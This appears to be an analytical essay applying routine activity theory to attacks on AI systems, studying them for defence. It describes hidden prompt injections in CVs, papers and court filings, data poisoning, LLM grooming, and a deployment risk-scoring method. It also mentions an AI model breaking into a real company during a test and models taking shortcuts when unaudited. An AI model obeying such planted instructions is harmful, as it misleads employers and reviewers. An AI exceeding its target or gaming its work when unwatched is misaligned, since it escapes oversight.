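Routine activity theory can account for such people, because Felson and Clarke judge a target's value from the offender's point of view, and that value can be personal or symbolic. But Cohen and Felson took the inclination to crime as given, so their theory can't be used to estimate how many people hate driverless taxis. This matters little for professional thieves, since somebody will usually try to rob a profitable target. It matters a great deal for protesters, because a taxi that has been safe for a year can be set on fire a week after a political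 crisis, even if the street and the guards are the same.

### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants write the whole document that screening software reads, and they can usually send it for free. They can hide a line just by using white text or a tiny font. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* mentions instructional videos on TikTok and YouTube and free templates, some of which may add hidden text to CVs without the applicants' knowledge.

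Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their program looked for text invisible to human readers, then used a language model to judge whether it was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1 per cent.

The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, but their checks suggest that about 14 per cent of the flags were false alarms. They also read 100 CVs that had passed two detectors and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of 3 per cent. The true share could be anywhere from just under 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

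More than nine in ten of the flagged CVs contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills. About 140, or one in 1,400 of all the CVs, contained an instruction to the software. Hidden keywords are older than AI chatbots. In the half of the data that goes back to 2019, the share of flagged CVs stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent by late 2025. By then, that series no longer showed the noticeable increase that the paper's abstract describes over the past one to two years. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became afraid of being caught. Some may also have found that the trick didn't help.

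HRreview reports that ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, finds hidden text in about 10 per cent of the CVs it scans, a much higher share than hireEZ found. The two companies probably count different things or see different applicants. Accidental hidden text doesn't explain the gap, because only about 2 per cent of hireEZ's CVs looked suspicious even before the language model dismissed the innocent ones.

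Zhang and colleagues did not test whether hidden text won anyone an interview. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *This is an Excellent Paper*. They hid demands for full marks in student essays and research papers and had AI models grade them about 40,000 times. The demands raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points on three leading models of late 2025, and by nearly 20 points on GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model. An employer that screens thousands of CVs has a reason to choose a cheap model. The employer may not learn of the attempts, since even the leading models mentioned the hidden text in only 1.4 per cent of trials.

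An applicant can't stay anonymous, because a CV without a name and a phone number is useless. What he risks is the interview he might have got honestly. Let b be his chance of an interview with an honest CV, g what the hidden line adds to that chance, and d the chance that the employer finds the line and rejects him. He gains if

g > b·d/(1 − d)

If employers catch one in ten applicants who use the trick, an applicant with a 20 per cent chance of success benefits only if it adds more than 2.2 percentage points. An applicant with a 2 per cent chance needs it to add only 0.22 points. The weakest applicants therefore have the least to lose, unless employers share the names of people they catch.

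Applicants who get caught are not always rejected. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a British recruiter, Louis Taylor, who found an instruction to ChatGPT only because he had turned all the text in a CV black. He phoned the applicant, and HRreview quotes him as saying some managers consider the trick a stroke of genius. Another recruiter quoted there, Natalie Park, rejects such applicants and says she finds one almost every week.

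Khodayari and colleagues found that some employers also hide instructions in online application forms to expose applicants who let an AI agent apply for them.

### Authors, reviewers and litigants

Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (July 2025) revealed that researchers at 14 academic institutions had hidden instructions in their papers so that chatbots would praise the papers if reviewers pasted them in. An accepted paper earns its authors no money directly, but careers in computer science depend on acceptance at a few conferences.

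Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with hidden prompts on arXiv, a site where researchers post drafts. Ten contained requests for a positive review, three for acceptance and two for both, while three contained a detailed review outline in which every weakness was minor. Seven used the same sentence, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* traces the practice to a November 2024 social media post by a scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia. Lin could find only prompts left in public drafts, so 18 is a minimum.

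One author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the practice as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin answers that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by requesting a review of a completely different paper, whereas all 18 instructions helped the author.

In *Publication Ethics*, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also rejected the defence, comparing a hidden prompt to a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. They had found a handful of cases among the papers accepted for 2025 and reported the authors to the conference's board, but with the conference about a week away, they let the papers stand.

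A year later the organisers set a trap that meets Lin's test. They hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. The trap caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They had written 795 of the flagged reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule.

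The researchers who hid prompts in their papers in 2025 were right that some reviewers were cheating, and a conference's honest use of the same trick to catch them worked. But when another conference, NeurIPS, copied it in 2026, the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the hidden text in a paper he was reviewing and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that he withdrew the rejection after finding the same thing in a second paper.

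*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) describes a Connecticut man, representing himself, who hid instructions in his court filings for any AI system that read them. He said he was auditing the court to see whether anyone read his pleadings. He did it again after a warning, and on the morning of his hearing he filed a document with a hidden greeting. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the attack could not have worked. The judge took away his right to file electronically and made him file on paper, which also prevents the attack because white text doesn't show when printed on white paper.

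A Brazilian labour court imposed a joint penalty of 10 per cent of the value of the claim on two lawyers for an attempted prompt injection. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) says they wanted to influence the court's AI. But *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, says their text asked for a superficial defence, which would make the opposing lawyers the target.

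### Tay and the driverless taxis

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it in less than a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, some by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. Nobody made money from it, but Tay offered pranksters open access, instant replies and a large audience, and nobody at Microsoft checked its posts before they appeared. How a chatbot fares can depend heavily on who can reach it. Microsoft said that XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had run in China since 2014, had no comparable trouble.

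Driverless taxis have attracted pranks, protests and vandalism. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, a tactic that needs no skill, does no damage and looks good in a photograph. The activists complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and filmed everyone they passed. The cone triggers a safety rule that makes a car stop and wait for help when it can't tell whether it is safe to move. The malware comment that mentions a nuclear weapon works in a similar way, because it is meant to make an AI analyst refuse to go on.

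Fortune (2026) reports that a prankster arranged for 50 cars from Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, to be ordered to the same street. The cars were responding to ride requests, so nobody had to fool a model.

Other attacks were violent. In February 2024, according to Fortune (2024), a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown broke a Waymo car's windows and set off fireworks inside it while some onlookers cheered. In June 2025, protesters against immigration raids in Los Angeles burned at least five Waymo cars. heise online's *Vandalism* quotes Waymo's view that its cars simply happened to be there and were not deliberately attacked. This is plausible because Fortune (2025) reports that people also vandalised rental scooters. But the crowd may also have chosen the cars deliberately, since people had attacked them before when there was no protest nearby, and Santa Monica Daily Press says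 observers think they became targets partly as symbols of intrusive technology and surveillance.

Software that replaces a car's driver also removes someone who could protect the car, though burning the car does not exploit any weakness in that software. NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests* reports that some Uber and Lyft drivers see the vandalism as proof that a human driver deters attackers. They compete with driverless cars and so have a reason to say this, but an empty car has nobody in it to object, drive off or get hurt.

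The cars' cameras protect them only weakly. OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024) describes a man accused of slashing tyres in San Francisco over three days. The cameras recorded him, which helped prosecutors but did not prevent further slashing. In August 2025 the city charged another man over several incidents, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). If the charges are right, two people account for a good part of the city's recorded attacks, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to how many residents are hostile.

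### Artists and site owners

Some attackers believe the AI company wronged them first. Many illustrators object that developers trained image generators on their work without asking. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program that artists can use to alter their pictures in ways people hardly notice. A model trained on enough of these pictures learns false associations, so a request for a dog might produce something like a cat.

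Artists use Nightshade to poison their pictures, which harms only developers who take them. Nightshade's makers say they want to make unlicensed pictures so troublesome that paying artists becomes cheaper. In the expected-profit formula, they are raising the cost per picture for the company that collects them. No commercial developer seems to have reported serious damage, and developers can filter out suspicious images or rely on older collections. An artist who cared only about profit would probably not bother, because she does the work and all artists share any benefit. Many use such tools anyway, which suggests that resentment or principle matters more to them than the likely result.

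Website operators have similar grievances. They have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone, but crawlers can ignore it. Some operators now lead crawlers that ignore the file into endless mazes of worthless pages, and thousands of pages contain hidden instructions telling AI systems not to copy them.

Lin's test for a genuine trap also applies here. An instruction not to train on a page is a request the owner could reasonably make openly. A hidden command to delete a database protects nothing and could hurt a user whose assistant merely opened the page. The activists who stopped cars with cones are harder to classify. They wanted to protect the public from the cars, but a car stopped in the road can delay the same buses and emergency vehicles.

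### States that write for chatbots

A government may want a chatbot to repeat its version of events. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian stories in dozens of languages. Few people read them, and in early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that they might instead be meant for the programs that collect text for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming". The sites may equally have been meant for search engines, or to impress their funders.

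Studies of the effect have reached different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots often repeated false claims that the network had spread. It built its questions around those claims, and some were leading or imitated a propagandist, so the result shows how chatbots perform under unfavourable conditions. An academic audit published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that chatbots seldom repeated the claims or cited the sites. Citations appeared mainly where reliable sources had written little. The audit attributed the problem to these gaps in coverage and concluded that there was little evidence of successful grooming.

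The second explanation fits how chatbots search the web. If a chatbot reads ten pages before answering, it can choose from thousands of established sources on who started the war in Ukraine, but the network may have written eight of the ten pages it reads about an invented scandal in a small town. Seeding therefore works best on questions that few people ask unless a rumour has prompted them. Reputable outlets can publish corrections where reliable coverage is missing, and an AI company can exclude the network's known sites from its search results, although the network can register new web addresses cheaply.

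Cost and punishment do little to deter a state attacker like this. Copying articles by machine is cheap, and a government can pay for sites that earn nothing. The network kept publishing after the French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. Because it costs so little to run, its continued publishing is poor evidence that it works.

### A terrorist's checklist applied to a taxi

In *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), Graeme Newman and Ronald Clarke, who devised CRAVED for thieves, proposed that terrorists prefer targets that are exposed, vital, iconic, legitimate, destructible, occupied, near and easy (EVIL DONE). "Legitimate" means that the attacker's sympathisers would think the attack justified. The people who attacked the taxis were not terrorists, but they also chose targets for what they symbolised.

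| | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|
| Exposed | High: it drives and waits on public streets |
| Vital | Low: passengers can take another car |
| Iconic | High: burning cars became a key image of the Los Angeles protests |
| Legitimate | High for people who see it as a surveillance machine, low for most others |
| Destructible | High: fireworks are enough |
| Occupied | Low: a few passengers at most, and often none |
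| Near | High in the cities where it operates |
| Easy | High: there is no driver, and a cone stops it |

The ratings are rough judgements. A terrorist who wanted many deaths or a paralysed city would choose another target, because the taxi scores low on "vital" and "occupied". For a protester, the low "occupied" score is an advantage, because attacking an empty car hurts nobody and so is easier to defend to his friends.

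The list also separates qualities that an operator can change from those it can't. Waymo can't stop its cars from being famous, but it reduced their exposure to attack during demonstrations by suspending service in central Los Angeles.

Ease of access predicts these attacks about as well as it predicts theft. Tay answered any Twitter user, recruiters must accept strangers' CVs, and driverless taxis share the street with everyone. Guardianship also matters, because hidden text is useless if only a person reads the document. Raising the price of each attempt makes spam unprofitable, but it matters little to someone who wants one job or one photograph of a burning car. Identity checks are also a weak deterrent to people who sign their applications, post their pranks or think they are in the right.

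## Ranking deployments by expected attack

A company that runs several AI systems can rarely protect all of them equally well, so it has to guess which ones attackers will choose. Eight questions cover most of the differences between the systems criminals attack and those they ignore. Each answer scores 2 points if it favours attackers and 0 if it discourages them.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
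|---|---|---|---|
| Worth: what does an attacker gain from one wrong output? | Nothing he can use or sell | Under $100 | $100 or more |
| Keeping: can he keep the gain? | No | Partly | Usually |
| Copies: how many can a stranger reach? | None | Some | Very many |
| Try: what does one attempt cost? | Over $100, or a break-in | $1 to $100 | Under $1 |
| Feedback: when does he learn the result? | Weeks later or never | Slowly or in part | Within minutes |
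| Identity: what must he show? | His real name | A false or borrowed name | Nothing |
| Watching: does whoever bears the loss keep watch? | Closely | Partly or late | No |
| Substitute: is there an easier way to the same gain? | Much easier | About as easy | No |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, but a scorer who has written them down can't quietly move them after the attacks come in.

How much an attack is worth depends on who would carry it out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an assistant that handles a user's email and calendar with the user's access rights. The user gains nothing by misleading it, because he can already do everything it can. A stranger who sends him an email might get the assistant to leak confidential messages or write to colleagues in his name. The operator should base a deployment's score on the person with the most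 to gain, who often isn't the customer.

A system that scores 0 for worth, keeping or substitute belongs in a lower group whatever its total. In the expected-profit formula, the value of a success and the share the attacker keeps both multiply the number of attempts, so if either is zero, even a million free attempts earn nothing. A thief also won't take a hard route when a much easier one leads to the same money. A low score on the other questions matters less, because a large enough gain can make up for an expensive attempt or a watchful bank.

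### Scores for eight systems

| System | Worth | Keeping | Copies | Try | Feedback | Identity | Watching | Substitute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Agent that can pay | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Remote identity check | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Card-fraud model | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
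| Shopping recommender | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| *Lower group* | | | | | | | | | |
| Customer-service chatbot without tools | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Medical-image classifier | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Factory inspection camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are judgements, and another scorer would change some of them. The agent gets only 1 for copies because few owners let an agent spend money without asking. The card-fraud model gets 0 for watching because banks and shops check payments constantly and bear most card losses. The medical classifier gets 0 for substitute because a dishonest clinic owner can write a false record instead. The factory camera checks the factory's own products, so no outsider gains when it passes a faulty one. A camera that inspected deliveries would score higher, since a supplier could use its mistakes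 to sell bad parts.

The chatbot has as many points as the recommender only because it is easy to reach and question, which shows why the lower group is necessary.

Changing one score by a point usually swaps two neighbouring systems in the ranking, but because of the rule about zeros, a few scores can move a system into a different group. The recommender would drop into the lower group if a scorer thought ordinary advertising was a much easier way to sell goods than fake reviews, though the use of fake reviews by thousands of Amazon sellers suggests it isn't.

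### Comparison with the record

| Rank | System | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spam filter | Constant attack for more than twenty years |
| 2 | Agent that can pay | One theft of at least $155,000 and a handful of web pages that ask agents for money |
| 3 | Remote identity check | A $77 million tax fraud in China, many reported attempts, success rate unknown |
| 4 | Card-fraud model | 3.2 million cases of remote card fraud in Britain in 2025 |
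| 5 | Shopping recommender | Thousands of requests a day for paid Amazon reviews in 2020 |
| 6 | Chatbot without tools | Frequent pranks and probing, few known losses |
| 7 | Medical-image classifier | Researchers' demonstrations |
| 8 | Factory inspection camera | No well-known case |

The method separates the five systems that criminals attack for money from the three they mostly leave alone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method's questions come from studying many of the same cases.

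The order within the upper group is poor. Thieves attack card payments far more than they attack agents or identity checks, yet the card-fraud model comes fourth, mainly because it scores 0 for watching. Banks watch payments so closely because thieves attack them so often, so close watching can be a sign of heavy attack as well as a deterrent. Without the watching question, the card-fraud model ties with the agent for second place. An operator should probably leave that question out to predict attempts and keep it in to predict losses.

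The agent ranks too high, at least for now. Three levels of points can't capture a thousandfold difference, and the number of agents that can pay unsupervised may differ from the number of mailboxes by far more than that. An operator that knows its own numbers will do better using them in the formula. Thieves may also be slow to change methods that still make money, which is plausible, but anyone could use that explanation to excuse any failed prediction.

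The method also underestimates the risk to some systems. A driverless taxi would score 0 for worth because burning one earns nothing, but protesters have burned several. Tay had nothing to steal either, but users still ruined it. The questions cover only what an attacker could gain, so they miss attacks motivated by resentment or mischief. Operators of famous or disliked products should also consider whether images of an attack would attract attention.

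Insiders are also easy to overlook. Strangers can't reach a factory camera, but a worker who expects it to replace him stands next to it all day and sees at once whether a trick has worked. The employees who sabotaged data labelling in Grosse's survey had a similar motive and similar access.

### Giving the chatbot money

The score can change sharply while the model stays the same, for example when a shop lets its chatbot send $50 vouchers, as in the earlier case.

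| Version of the chatbot | Scores that change | Total | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only answers questions | | 9 | Lower |
| Can send $50 vouchers | Worth 0 to 1, keeping 0 to 2, substitute 0 to 1 | 13 | Upper |
| Sends them only to customers who have logged in | Identity 2 to 1 | 12 | Upper |
| Also holds each voucher for a week while staff check it | Keeping 2 to 1, watching 1 to 0 | 10 | Upper |

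Adding vouchers moves the chatbot from sixth place to second, just behind the spam filter. The two safeguards bring it level with the card-fraud model. The programmers who add the vouchers may think of them as a small feature, and a security review from the chatbot's launch would cover little of the new risk. Companies should therefore score a system again whenever they give it a new power, even if they haven't changed the model.

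### Sutton's objection

Sutton (2018), in *Routine Activity Theory's 'Mindless' Chemistry Meme*, argues that the theory's three elements can't explain crime because nobody can identify them until the crime is over. In one of his examples, from a night out in Swansea, two men abused and tried to assault two cage fighters who were in fancy dress, wearing dresses and wigs. The fighters knocked them down. They had looked like suitable targets without a capable guardian and turned out not to be, but the attempted assault was still a crime.

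The philosopher Karl Popper thought that anyone proposing a scientific theory should say what evidence would make them give it up. Sutton thinks the three elements fail this test because they fit every outcome. He lists 100 publications, including one of his own, that repeat the claim that the elements cause crime.

The same reasoning can explain any outcome for an AI agent after the fact. A robbery can be explained by saying that the agent had no capable guardian, and the absence of one by saying that the agent had a guardian or wasn't a suitable target.

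A scorer can answer most of the eight questions before anyone attacks, because the price of an account, a payment limit and the delay before an attacker sees a result are facts about the deployment. Cohen and Felson's figures for value per pound likewise did not depend on whether anyone stole the goods. "Watching" needs more care, and the scorer should record who checks which decisions and how soon, without judging whether the guard is "capable".

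Scores published in January can then prove wrong by December. A random guess at which three of eight systems thieves will attack least has a one in 56 chance of being right, so a correct prediction would be fairly good evidence for the method, provided the scorer had fixed the deadline and the definition of an attack in advance. Otherwise the scorer could explain a failure by saying that attackers needed more time.

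This reply defends the scores but not every use of the theory. Sutton also wants criminologists to measure what offenders and guardians perceive, which the eight questions mostly don't cover. A thief who doesn't know that a chatbot can send vouchers won't attack it for them. Advertisements on criminal forums could show which systems thieves think are worth attacking, and an operator could compare those with its own scores. As for the protesters, the theory deliberately leaves out motivation, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Felson preferred to write of a "likely" offender for that reason.

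### What incident collections count

Testing the scores requires a count of attacks. Neither MITRE ATLAS (the public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI) nor the AI Incident Database can provide one.

The case studies in ATLAS include both real attacks and authorised tests. CTID (2024), the MITRE centre that helps expand it, described a batch of new case studies as "based on real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". Red teams attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, nevertheless calls all 57 ATLAS case studies "real-world".

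Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded its techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. One real attack is enough to make a technique "realized", so the grades don't measure how common a technique is. The number of case studies has grown from 33 to 57 since September 2025. Much of that growth may reflect the collectors' effort, because *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits a project backed by 16 companies with more than 20 new case studies.

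Counting errors can spread from one paper to another. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) analysed "89 real-world ML attack scenarios", but the sources it lists add up to 88: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the academic literature. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* later cited the 89 as evidence that convolutional neural networks, which are used mostly for images, are among the most attacked models. Academics have long favoured image classifiers for demonstrating attacks, so this finding may reflect researchers' choice of targets more than criminals'.

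The AI Incident Database includes incidents with no attacker, such as car crashes and biased algorithms. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. Attacks are difficult to pick out because the detailed classifications are optional. At the time of the paper, the database held more than 750 incidents, but only 188 had a classification of the system's goals, methods and failures.

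An entry about hacking may involve an AI as the attacker rather than the target. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* lists a July 2026 case in which one of Anthropic's models, during a security test, broke into a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target.

The database also misses a great deal. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that it depends on the press, which prefers surprising or controversial stories, and that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of these stories, almost all in English. Ordinary bank fraud is therefore probably underrepresented. Famous companies, by contrast, get plenty of entries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's fame and hundreds of millions of users could explain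 this as easily as weak security.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) covers only 32 AI security incidents, even after combining earlier reports with newly collected ones. Published accounts of attacks usually said too little about the company and its system to allow a thorough study of the attackers' motives.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by separating crimes from demonstrations. For example, researchers showed in 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The paper about the attack called it a "real-world" exploit, but the registry records it as a demonstration because no customer is known to have been harmed.

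| Type of record | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported by whoever found it | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Fewer than a quarter of the registry's 487 records are attacks in the wild. Among its records of generative AI systems that acted themselves, 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, against 8 per cent of those about assistants. These percentages don't reliably measure the relative danger of the two kinds of system. Kumar and colleagues warn that the mix of crimes, accidents and demonstrations differs greatly between the two groups, and nobody knows how many systems of each kind are in use.

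### Attacks per million uses

Cohen and Felson could tell that thieves preferred cars to furniture only because they compared thefts with purchases. The equivalent for AI is the number of attacks in the wild per million uses. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest a template for defining such a rate precisely: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. The operator of the voucher chatbot could ask how many of the conversations that reach it each quarter include a deliberate attempt to get an undeserved voucher.

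Some existing figures convert into rough rates:

| System | Event | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Fraudulent plays | 80,000 plays |
| hireEZ's store of CVs | Hidden instructions to screening software | 700 CVs |
| Common Crawl's archive of the web | Pages with a prompt injection | 8 pages |

The rates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, so even large errors would leave the order unchanged. But they aren't strictly comparable. One streaming fraudster like Michael Smith can generate hundreds of thousands of plays a day, whereas a job applicant usually hides one line in one CV. Operators should therefore count attackers or campaigns as well as attempts, where they can tell them apart. The web figure counts pages, but an agent's owner needs to know how many of them the agent visits.

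Counts of incident entries make a poor numerator for a rate, because a database can miss most cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025, and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

A company's own records are better, but they depend on how hard it looks for attacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares AI use with incidents for insurers, notes that the number of accounts a company bans partly reflects its spending on detection. Checking a random sample of decisions avoids this bias but works only where attacks are common. Showing that the rate is below 10 per million would take about 300,000 checks, so for rare attacks an operator has to rely on losses that somebody notices.

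The attack rate can also fall while the number of attacks grows. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations and 2,000 attacks one year, then 40 million conversations and 4,000 attacks the next. The rate has halved, but the staff who deal with attacks have twice as much work. Mengesha and colleagues would call a trend like this "mitigating", because exposure is growing while harm per use falls. Operators should publish both the rate and the number of attacks.

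Most of the data is available only to the companies that run these systems. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calls partnerships with those companies the most direct way to get the missing denominators. Few of them have a reason to volunteer the data, but British banks already publish card-fraud losses per £100 spent, which is almost exactly Cohen and Felson's measure.

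### Has anyone tested the theory on AI targets?

No published study appears to have tested whether routine activity theory predicts which AI systems people attack. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) includes crimes against AI as a category, and Tong describes AI as a vulnerable target, but Tong's article synthesizes other people's work. In another literature review, Tezcan (2025) asks how the theory might deal with AI crime and notes that few studies have examined its explanatory power.

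The existing experiments treat the AI as the offender. For example, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether AI models take fewer shortcuts when a note says that a human auditor reviews every file change. *Displacing big data*, a chapter on how criminals get round systems that detect card fraud, malware and other online crime, comes closer to testing the theory, but it concerns systems that criminals already attack. A test would also need systems that they ignore.

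A company could test the theory at little cost by giving its chatbot the power to send vouchers in one country at a time, in random order. It could compare attempted voucher fraud per million conversations in each country, before and after the change, with the rate in countries still waiting. If the theory is right, attempts should rise soon after each change. If they hadn't risen after a year, the scores would be giving too much weight to what a wrong output is worth. Word might spread to the waiting countries and prompt some people to try early, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.
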